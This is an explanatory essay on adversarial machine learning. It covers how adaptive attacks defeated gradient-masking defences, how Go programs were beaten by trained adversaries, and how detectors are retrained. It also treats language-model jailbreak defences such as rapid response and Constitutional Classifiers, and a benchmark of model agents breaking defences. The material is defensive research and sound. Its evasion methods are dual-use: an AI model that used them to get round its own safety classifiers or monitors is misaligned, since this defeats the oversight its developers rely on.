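# Adversarial defences with and without detection: why attackers break them, and what each kind can do

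## Attacks, defences and attacks on defences

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems err, and what the systems' builders can do about it. Its central object is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In the textbook case, someone changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier then puts the photograph in the wrong class. Other examples are a spam email with a few innocent words added, and a prompt worded to get a chatbot to give an answer that its makers trained it to withhold.

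Research on adversarial attacks is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few chosen words in a spam email would get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. The field drew wide attention only in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep networks for object recognition with imperceptible changes to images. Biggio and Roli also separate attacks on a finished model (evasion) from attacks that corrupt the data a model learns from (poisoning). The debate about detection is mostly about evasion, but poisoning also matters when a defence keeps learning from the inputs it receives in use.

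### A classifier with three inputs

A classifier might have three weights, w = (1, -2, 3), and receive three numbers, x = (1, 1, 0.5). Its score is w·x, the sum of each input times its weight, which is 1 - 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. Because the score is above zero, the classifier outputs "positive".

Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, a limit called the perturbation budget and usually written ε (epsilon). To lower the score as far as this limit allows, the attacker needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. For a linear score the gradient is w, here (1, -2, 3), so increasing the first or third input raises the score and increasing the second lowers it. The attacker therefore lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second, which gives (0.9, 1.1, 0.4). The score falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6 to 0.9 - 2.2 + 1.2 = -0.1,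 and the answer flips to "negative".

Any budget above 0.5/6, or about 0.083, would have been enough. Random noise of the same size is much less effective, because only one of the eight ways to move every input up or down by exactly 0.1 flips the class. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. With n weights of equal size, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to n, while random shifts mostly cancel and typically grow with the square root of n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the worst direction moves a linear score roughly 388 times as far as typical noise, and a change too small to see can still flip the class.

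A deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from one input to the next. The attacker therefore works in small steps, each time computing the gradient at the current image, changing the image slightly, and pulling it back inside the budget if it has gone outside. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker has to search among wordings instead.

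### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access sees the model's internals and can compute the gradient directly, while one with black-box access sees only the model's answers. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. White-box access means knowing all four, and they recommend assuming it for worst-case tests. An attacker who knows only some of them can collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, attack the substitute and try the results on the target. They also point out that even black-box attackers know something about the target. For example, anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what its training images looked like.

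Keeping a model secret protects it less than it might seem to. In the three-input example, an attacker who can read the score needs only four queries to learn all the weights. The original input scores 0.5, and raising each input in turn by 0.1 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 from each of these three scores and dividing by 0.1 gives the weights 1, -2 and 3. An attacker who sees only the class needs more queries, to find the point where the answer changes. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that such an attacker can still recover the solutions that a gradient would have given, even against a defence that responds to the queries.

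When a defence includes a detector, attackers may also differ in what they know about it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes between an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type but not its parameters, and one who knows it completely. A claim that a detector works means little unless its author says which of these attackers it worked against.

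### Why the order of moves matters

Somebody attacks, the defender responds, and then somebody attacks the response. This last move is the counter-counter attack, which the research literature usually calls an adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The terms are not settled. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) calls the same move a "defense-aware counter-attack", while in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) the defender makes the "counter attack", by attacking each incoming input and measuring how far the input has to move before its class changes.

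Spammers and the people who build spam filters have repeatedly adapted to each other. Biggio and Roli recount how filters learned to recognise the words of spam, and spammers misspelled those words and padded their messages with harmless ones. In 2005 spammers moved the text into attached images. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures. Spammers then added noise to the images so that the software could not read the text, and defenders turned to classifiers trained on low-level visual features. The same pattern occurs in image forensics. According to *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020), each detector built to catch the traces of a previous evasion prompts attackers to anticipate it, in "a never-ending iterative loop with unforeseeable outcomes".

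A paper proposing a defence usually tests it against a fixed set of known attacks (a static evaluation) and reports how few succeed. This flatters the defence, because attackers can study the published method and design new attacks against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may construct a new attack with knowledge of the change. The paper also recommends counting the best attack for each image separately. Suppose that two attacks each fool a model on half of the test images, but on opposite halves. Either attack alone makes the model look 50% robust, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image.

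In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be designed for each defence.

An attacker needs to find only one change within the budget that causes an error, while a defender needs a model that withstands every such change. *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, a student thesis by Marro (2022), formalises this advantage. It proves that the attacker's problem is NP-complete (hard to solve in the worst case, but with solutions that are quick to check) and that the defender's is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that most theorists believe to be strictly harder. These are worst-case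 results, so they don't show how well any particular defence works, and in practice attackers settle for good guesses.

Detectors are also vulnerable to an attacker who moves after the defender. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) describes a hypothetical fixed detector that catches 99.9% of attacks, and an attacker who has a copy of it. The attacker tests 3,000 adversarial inputs on the copy and sends only the three or so that get through, so the defender's detector catches none of them. The paper proposes building a large family of detectors and picking one at random for each input, only after the input arrives, so that the attacker cannot check beforehand whether it will get through.

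Defenders can also simulate likely attacks, prepare defences against them and repeat the process before the system goes into use, which Biggio and Roli call proactive security. *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection* (2014) did this for web security. Its algorithm derives extra detectors from simulated evasions and flags a site if the original detector flags it or if enough of the extra ones do, such as six out of nine. The approach is limited because the defender must guess how attackers will adapt. The alternative is to keep updating the defence while it is in use, as new attacks come to light.

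### Two questions to ask of a defence

*MetaAdvDet* (2019) makes the usual division between defences that try to get the attacked image classified correctly and detectors, which only have to identify it. This describes much of the literature reasonably well, but it combines two separate questions. One is whether the defence checks for an attack, and the other is what the system can still do afterwards. Any answer to the first can go with any answer to the second, and much of the dispute over detection is easier to follow when the two are kept separate.

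Feature squeezing defends a classifier without trying to detect attacks. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, by Brink and colleagues, describes how the defender reduces every image's colour depth and smooths out differences between pixels before the classifier receives it. This leaves an attacker less room to hide a change. The classifier then gives an answer for every image, attacked or not. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, also works without detection.

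Brink and colleagues also describe a monitor that tracks the model's loss, a measure of its error. It marks unexpected values as suspicious and stops the model, so the system abstains from answering or acting. Detectors can also look at several inputs together. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) compares the problem to account log-ins, where a service reacts to a run of bad attempts, and tests detectors that store the last 50 queries and raise an alert when new ones resemble them too closely. An attacker using PGD who did not succeed at the first step usually triggered an alert with the next query.

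Some defences detect an attack and still make a decision. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) studied teams of artificial agents that coordinate by sending each other messages, some of which an attacker has replaced. Their defence reconstructs the messages so that the team can keep working together. The image detector in *The Odds are Odd* also supplies a corrected class. A recent language-model defence, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), scores each prompt once with a dot product of the same form as w·x above. It changes the model's internal computation for the whole answer only if the score passes a threshold. Its stated threat model lets the attacker optimise prompts against the frozen detector, which is the order of moves described earlier.

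The remaining combination is a defence that removes a capability without trying to detect attacks. For example, if an email assistant has no permission to send messages, no prompt can make it send one, whether the prompt comes from an attacker or from the assistant's owner. The restriction applies to every use, even when nobody is attacking.

The two questions also require different measurements. Any defence should be measured by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal with the defence in place. A detector also needs a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, because a detector that flags everything stops every attack. A system that has to act should also be measured by how often it still acts correctly under attack, since a system that always abstains has an attack success rate of zero.

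### How a survey of reinforcement learning sorts defences

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward, and a multi-agent system has several such agents working together or competing. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on these systems and defences against them, narrowing 350 papers to 57. Attackers have more options here than with images. They can alter what an agent observes, the action it takes, or the messages between agents. They can also send false messages from a hostile agent, or act in the shared environment in ways that lead an opponent into situations it handles badly.

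The survey sorts defences into seven types, including adversarial training, adversarial detection and input alteration. Input alteration removes the harmful part of an observation or message, and the survey records whether each method of this type has to detect the attack first.

| Input-alteration defence | Needs detection? | Attack it counters | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQWAE (an auto-encoder) | No | Altered observations | Positive |
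| Blinding | No | Hostile behaviour in the environment | Not evaluated |
| Observation masking | No | Hostile behaviour in the environment | Negative |
| Message filtering for robust cooperation | Yes | False messages | Not evaluated |
| Instance-based defence | Yes | Altered observations | Not evaluated |
| Message filter (Xue and colleagues) | Yes | Altered messages | Not evaluated |

Methods that skip detection have to assume something about the attacker, such as the size of the change, and they risk throwing away information that the agent could have used, as observation masking did. Standen and colleagues expect methods that detect first to be more precise, because they can remove just the malicious part. The table gives little support for this so far, because none of the three methods that need detection has a recorded effect on performance.

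The 2023 survey by Standen and colleagues does not claim that defences without detection fall to a counter-counter attack while detectors trade control for the ability to update, though some of its observations are relevant to parts of that argument. It reports that adversarial training in reinforcement learning gives robustness only against the attack used in training. But its warning about evasion concerns detectors, which attackers had already evaded in image classification. Standen and colleagues knew of no such tests in reinforcement learning. They also caution that an agent that retrains during use may learn from data the attacker has shaped. Their ideal defence would remove the hostile part of an observation during an attack and keep the rest, so that the agent can continue acting. They found that many defences had been tested only against the attack they were built for, and they believe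 that combining defences before and during an attack will work better than using either alone.

Attacks on this kind of system have since become more selective. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, assume white-box access and use the gradient to choose which agent to target, which of its incoming messages to alter and when. Their methods improved on earlier attacks in 15 of 30 scenarios, by an average of 42% in those 15. They tested the attacks against communication methods rather than defences, so the results are evidence of how exposed such teams are but provide little evidence about which defence would help.

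### Four positions

People who accept everything so far still disagree about which defences are worth building. Some hold that defences without detection will fail against the next attack, because the attacker designs it after the defence is fixed. The argument for detection is that a defender can revise an alarm each time an attack gets past it, although an alarm can only refuse an input and cannot produce the right decision. Sceptics can point to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and reply that a detector is another classifier for the attacker to fool, so detecting attacks is about as hard as resisting them. Those who favour defences that change the decision itself answer that a system that has to act needs a correct or safe action under attack, and that some of these defences provide one within stated limits.

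## The case that defences without detection fall to the next attack

Once in use, a defence without detection handles every input by the same rule, which an attacker can study for as long as it takes. If the system cannot detect attacks, the defender may never learn of a successful one and so have no reason to respond. The strongest form of the case against these defences is that a persistent attacker will eventually find any remaining error because the defence does not change.

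This matters because many well-known defences left the errors in place and only disrupted the usual method of finding harmful inputs, which is to follow the gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that attackers mostly respond with the same tools as before, changing only the objective to get around a particular defence.

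### Rounding in the three-input example

The classifier from the previous section had weights (1, -2, 3) and inputs (1, 1, 0.5), which gave a score of 0.5. Changing each input by 0.1 lowered the score to -0.1 and flipped the answer. Suppose the defender rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before the classifier receives it. The attacker's version, (0.9, 1.1, 0.4), rounds back to (1, 1, 0.5), so the score is 0.5 again and the attack fails.

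The rounding also removes the gradient. If the attacker raises any input by 0.01, the rounding removes the change and the score stays the same, so the slope is zero in every direction. PGD needs a slope to choose its next step, so if it starts from the original input, it never moves, however large the budget. A defender who tested only with this attack would record no successes and might conclude that the classifier had become robust.

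An attacker who knows about the rounding only has to move each number past the halfway point between two multiples, which is 0.125 away. Changing each input by 0.13 gives (0.87, 1.13, 0.37), which rounds to (0.75, 1.25, 0.25), so the defence turns each change of 0.13 into a change of 0.25. The score is now 0.75 - 2.5 + 0.75 = -1.0. Without the rounding, the same change would have lowered the score only to -0.28.

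Rounding protects this input a little, because the attacker now needs a budget of 0.125 instead of 0.083. But the gain depends on the inputs lying exactly on multiples of 0.25. With inputs of (1, 1, 0.4), lowering the third number by slightly more than 0.025 makes it round to 0.25, and the score drops from 0.5 to -0.25. Without rounding, the attacker would need to change all three numbers by 0.033 to flip the same input. So the defence makes some inputs harder to attack and others easier.

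The attacker still has to find out which way to push each number. With white-box access, the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the score but ignore it when computing the gradient, which gives (1, -2, 3) as before. With black-box access, raising each input in turn by 0.1 no longer changes the score. Raising each by 0.13 instead changes it by 0.25, -0.5 and 0.75, and dividing these changes by 0.25 gives the weights.

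### Three ways to lose a gradient, and how attackers get it back

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, sorts defences that hide gradients into three groups and gives an attack for each.

Rounding belongs to the first group, in which a step has no usable slope or its arithmetic is too unstable to compute one. The paper calls these shattered gradients. If g is the step that cleans the input and f is the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)). Defenders want g to leave ordinary images looking much the same, so g(x) is close to x and g's slope is roughly 1. The attacker therefore runs the input through g as usual, takes the gradient of f at g(x), and uses it as the gradient of the whole system. This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

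If g changes its input a great deal, the attacker needs a different smooth substitute. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp, but only when computing the gradient. Using the ramp to compute the network's output as well was far less effective against this defence and failed against another. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps.

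Defences in the second group make a random choice every time they run, such as resizing the image by a random amount. The attacker can use the gradient from one run to beat that run's random choice, but the next run makes a new one. Attackers therefore average the gradients from many runs, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose a defence ignores one of the three inputs at random. The possible gradients are (0, -2, 3), (1, 0, 3) and (1, -2, 0). Each has a zero in place of the ignored input's value, but their average is two-thirds of (1, -2, 3), which points in the direction the attacker wants.

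In the third group, the defence runs a long loop before classifying, and the gradient shrinks or grows at every pass until it is useless. If each of 50 passes transmits a tenth of a change, the overall slope is 10⁻⁵⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Attackers can get around the loop by reparameterisation, which means searching over a different set of variables. For example, some of these defences replace each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The attacker can search over the generator's settings, so that every candidate is already an image it can produce. An ideal replacement step would return such an image unchanged, so the attacker can leave the loop out of the gradient calculation.

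Masking often shows up in the defence's own test results. An attacker who sees the model's internals can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step, and random guessing should not succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. If the attacker can change the image without limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole image. Thermometer encoding failed the first check. Its developers' white-box attack left the model 80% accurate, while adversarial examples made for a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%.

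Another defence, based on error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell ten classes apart if all the images are identical, so the attack must have failed for some reason other than the defence's robustness.

### From defensive distillation to the 2018 re-evaluation

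Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, is an early example of the pattern. A classifier normally computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. In distillation, the defender trains a first network while dividing its scores by a large constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The defender then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities, using the same division, but removes the division when the network goes into use. Because the second network learned to produce scores large enough to match the probabilities after division, the gaps between its undivided scores are very large.

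For two classes whose scores differ by 200, the slope of the usual loss is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer again rounds to zero. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) therefore lists distillation among the vanishing-gradient defences. Carlini and Wagner broke distillation the year it appeared. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the attack only needs to divide the scores by a large constant. Dividing by 100 reduces the gap to 2 and brings the slope back to about 0.12, without changing which class has the highest score. The attack can then find the harmful inputs, which distillation had left in place.

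Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner checked how common the problem was. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness for their defences without mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the developers had set.

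Thermometer encoding was one of the seven. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, at a budget of 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. BPDA reduced this to 0%. The developers also reported 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training, which fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50% at this budget, so adding the encoding made the model weaker. The encoding had obstructed the attack used in training, so the combined model got little training against strong attacks.

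Another of the seven resized each image at random and padded its edges. Its developers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they called an attack over more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues brought accuracy down to 0% by averaging the gradients, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten. A third paper tested five ways of cleaning images, including reducing the colour depth, the same idea as the rounding example. The best had kept more than 60% accuracy, but it also fell to 0%.

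Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which uses an image generator as described above. They found adversarial images that the generator could produce, which would defeat a perfect version of the defence. The attack succeeded only 45% of the time against the real version, whose imperfect search for the closest generated image interfered with it.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

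The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020 failed in quite different ways.

One of them, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs it keeps and make the prediction jump. The gradient at any point then describes only a very small area around that point. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, and the model's accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0.16%. The model had also been adversarially trained, and adversarial training alone would have given much higher accuracy under attack.

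The error-correcting defence combines many small classifiers, so that some can be wrong without changing the answer. Its code passed their outputs through operations that nearly cancelled each other out mathematically but made the gradient unstable. An attack that removed those operations and used a different loss reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%, and repeatedly targeting each wrong class reduced it to below 5%.

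Ensemble diversity, which trains several models to disagree about the wrong answers, has no component that should hide gradients. Its developers reported 48% accuracy after ten steps of PGD, but they had stopped the attack too early. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and running the attack for longer lowered it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Attacking each image three times lowered it to 7%, and adding a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, lowered it to zero.

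The table gives results for defences without detection from both re-evaluations. The 2018 figures come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and the 2020 figures from Tramèr and colleagues. The budget is about 0.031 except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01. All the tests used CIFAR-10 except the one for random resizing, which used the larger ImageNet collection.

| Defence | Year of re-evaluation | What obstructed the first attacks | Accuracy under the first attacks | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
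|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | No usable slope | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves images towards likelier ones) | 2018 | Long computation | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 2020 | Jumps in the prediction | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | Unstable arithmetic | 57% | Under 5% |
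| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | Too few attack steps | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference (blends the image with others) | 2020 | Randomness | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net (drops pixels and rebuilds the image) | 2020 | Randomness and no usable slope | 35% | 15% |

Another of the thirteen defences, which used a new training loss, produced class scores similar to those of a distilled network, with one near 0 and the others near -200. Tramèr and colleagues tried dividing the scores by a constant, as in 2016, but this only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. The model computes a list of features for the image and picks the class whose fixed target point is closest, so they then moved the features directly towards the target point of a wrong class. This attack brought accuracy below 0.5%.

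Lindqvist responded to these failures with Target Training, a defence that tries to divert attacks. It gives the classifier two outputs for each real class and trains it so that an attack aimed at the nearest wrong class reaches the duplicate of the right one. The system then adds each pair of outputs together. Its accuracy under one widely used attack was 86.2%, higher than an ordinary classifier's 84.3% on unaltered images.

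This defence is closely fitted to particular attacks. For attacks that do not try to keep the change as small as possible, Lindqvist trained the model on examples from the attack and assumed that the attacker would use the same kind of attack. The diversion also works only while the attacker treats the duplicates as separate classes. An attacker who knows that the system adds the outputs in pairs could avoid the diversion by attacking the sums.

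### Go programs and freshly trained opponents

The evidence so far comes from image classifiers attacked with small changes to pixels, and much of it depends on hidden gradients. Experiments with the board game Go test the fixed-target argument without images or hidden gradients. KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary lost to human amateurs but beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Human players can easily learn to defend against this "cyclic" attack.

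In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of hardening Go programs. For each defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished program. The attacker could run the program's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it, so masking the gradients would have made no difference.

KataGo's developer had already put the first defence into practice. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play training games started from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program no longer lost to the original adversary, but new adversaries beat it. One of them used a trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rules then forbade it to recapture. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training. Tseng and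 colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the May 2024 version in more than half of their games.

For the second defence, in each of nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved program. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

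How often an adversary beats a Go program depends on how many search steps, called visits, the program takes before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Hardened program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
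| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences forced attackers to use more computing power. The program that had gone through nine rounds reliably beat the earlier adversaries it had trained against, and when it searched more deeply, it almost always beat the new adversary too. But it had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Small variations in a ring's shape, which make little difference to a human, were enough to defeat it again.

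During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence against them, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. But the fresh adversary needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the program it beat at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or moving to defences that keep updating while an adversary is still learning. The second suggestion is close to the argument for detection, although KataGo's developer had been revising a defence without detection all along. Each revision took months, and new adversaries beat the revised versions too.

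In Go, the adversary is one of the two players. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this kind of attack to bystanders, which can mislead trained agents in *StarCraft* and driving simulations without taking part in their tasks. They report from a small number of experiments that existing defences did not stop the attack.

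### Can a program do the attacker's work?

Breaking a defence has mostly required experts, so a weak defence may last for some time because no capable attacker has tried to break it. Automated attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had ruled out, would remove that protection.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how far language models could take over the work of breaking defences. They gave a model the paper describing a defence and the code that implements it, and asked for adversarial images that beat it. They started from about 612,000 research papers and narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of repairs, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. To these they added 24 implementations that two researchers had rewritten so that students on a self-study course could follow them.

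An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, broke 75% of the course versions of the defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course versions. Both sets contain similar ideas, so much of the difficulty seems to have come from untidy research code, which is a weak form of protection.

Published attacks already existed for some of these defences, and a model might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this inflated the results, because giving the model the attack paper did not noticeably improve its success. They also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the defence is worthless, since they may have run the defence with poor settings. Judging by these rates, models in early 2025 could already do some of the work that Tramèr and colleagues had reserved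 for people. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the rates are not a good estimate of what current models can do.

### Bad tests or bad defences?

One could accept all of these results and still reject the conclusion, on the grounds that researchers tested their defences badly and the failures are weak evidence about whether a defence without detection can work. Tramèr and colleagues partly agree. They call the problem "methodological rather than technical", because they needed no new attack techniques, and they say the ideas behind the defences may have some merit. ME-Net supports this last point. With the rest of the defence removed, its underlying classifier, trained on images with missing pixels, kept about 10% accuracy under attack, while a normally trained classifier would usually keep none.

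Poor testing certainly explains why ensemble diversity failed, since its developers ran ten steps and the successful attack needed 250. It explains the whole record less convincingly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet the thirteen defences still failed. Developers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own. Poor testing explains the Go results even less well, because the program was tested by training new adversaries against it and still lost after nine rounds of preparation.

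However, the re-evaluations can't give a failure rate for defences in general, because one covered a single conference and the other picked defences to illustrate different ideas. "Circumvented" also covers a wide range of outcomes. With mixup inference, the model's accuracy under attack was 43.9%, close to the 42.5% it had without the defence. The defence added almost nothing, but the model itself still resisted many attacks.

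That model owed its resistance to a form of adversarial training, which does not hide the gradient and is the main exception to the argument. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues could not push the model's accuracy below what its developers had claimed, and in their tests it kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle of new defences and successful attacks on them, but it also says that adversarial training has held up in tests, though it lowers ordinary accuracy and protects only against the kinds of change used in training. Most of the defences without detection that researchers have re-examined were much weaker than their developers believed, but not all of them fell completely to the next attack, and the exceptions work within narrow limits.

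Masking gradients may also help against a less capable attacker. Brink and colleagues consider masking useless in the white-box case but think it gives some protection if the attacker cannot build a good substitute model. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines the same question by testing nine defences against black-box attackers of increasing strength. Some protection is plausible because attacks copied from a substitute often fail. Tramèr and colleagues put the success rate of even the best ones at typically less than half. But an attacker who can query the real system does not need a substitute, even if the system returns only its final answers, so the protection depends on limiting or noticing the queries.

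The two re-evaluations also included detectors. One of the seven papers with obfuscated gradients in 2018 proposed a detection method, and at least four of the thirteen defences in 2020 were detectors. They failed too when the attacker knew how they worked. A detector that never changes gives the attacker a fixed target, just as a defence that rounds its inputs does, so if detection has an advantage, it has to come from what the defender does after an attack gets through.

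## The case for detection: an alarm can be revised

A detector is usually separate from the model it protects. When an attack gets past the detector, the defender can retrain it, change its threshold or replace it without changing the model. Training the model itself to resist the attack might also change its answers to ordinary requests, so the defender would have to recheck those.

Detection also leaves a record, which a defence such as rounding does not. A detector's log contains the inputs that set it off and, if users have accounts, shows which account sent each one. Suppose a detector misses half of attack attempts, and an attacker needs ten attempts to find one that works. This detector is a poor filter for single inputs, but if its misses are independent, the chance that all ten attempts pass unflagged is 1 in 1,024, so the defender will almost certainly have an account to investigate.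 Real misses are not fully independent, because an attacker who finds a blind spot can keep using it.

### From one caught attack to a new detector

The defender first needs an example of an attack that worked, perhaps from a user's report, a bug bounty or a slow check of past answers. Training on one example teaches a detector little beyond that example, so the defender generates many variants that use the same trick for different requests. The defender then trains the detector on these variants and on harmless inputs.

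Next, the defender checks for false positives. Suppose the detector gives each of 10,000 harmless prompts a score between 0 and 1, and the defender accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or ten prompts. Before retraining, a threshold of 0.80 flagged ten. Retraining raised the scores of some harmless prompts too, and 60 now exceed 0.80. The defender raises the threshold to 0.91, which only ten exceed, and checks that the attack and its variants still score above it. If they don't, the detector has not learned to tell them from harmless prompts and needs better examples. If they do, the defender deploys the new version, and the next attacker faces a different detector from the one the last attacker studied.

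Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this cycle in *Rapid Response* on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give answers its makers trained it to withhold. They gave the defender a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy. The best of their five methods used the variants to retrain Llama Guard 2, a small model that checks each prompt before the main model receives it, and then reset its threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level.

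After the guard was retrained using one example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions, such as the same request in a different cipher, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Both figures are averages over three protected models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones. A guard retrained only on the original examples let through about 12% of attacks, compared with about 1.3% for one trained on all their variants. Having a language model write text patterns to match the attacks also worked well on attacks of the same kind, but this method lost much more of its effect on the altered versions.

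However, Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, and nobody attacked the retrained guard, so this was a static evaluation. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks that evade it. They also assume that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They expect the approach to suit harms that take many exchanges, because learning from the first success is too late if one answer can do great damage.

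### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. To cover a new kind of misuse, the defender edits a written list of rules and generates new training data. The list, called a constitution, sets out permitted and forbidden content. For instance, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids explaining how to scale up production of restricted chemicals. A language model writes prompts and answers for each rule, and further steps translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers train on the result. One checks the prompt, and another rescores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop it midway.

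The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. One had seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error released up to 128 more tokens after the alarm had gone off.

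Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Few prompts succeeded even without safety training, probably because participants had reworded many questions until they were no longer clearly harmful. Still, the detectors stopped far more of these attacks than safety training did.

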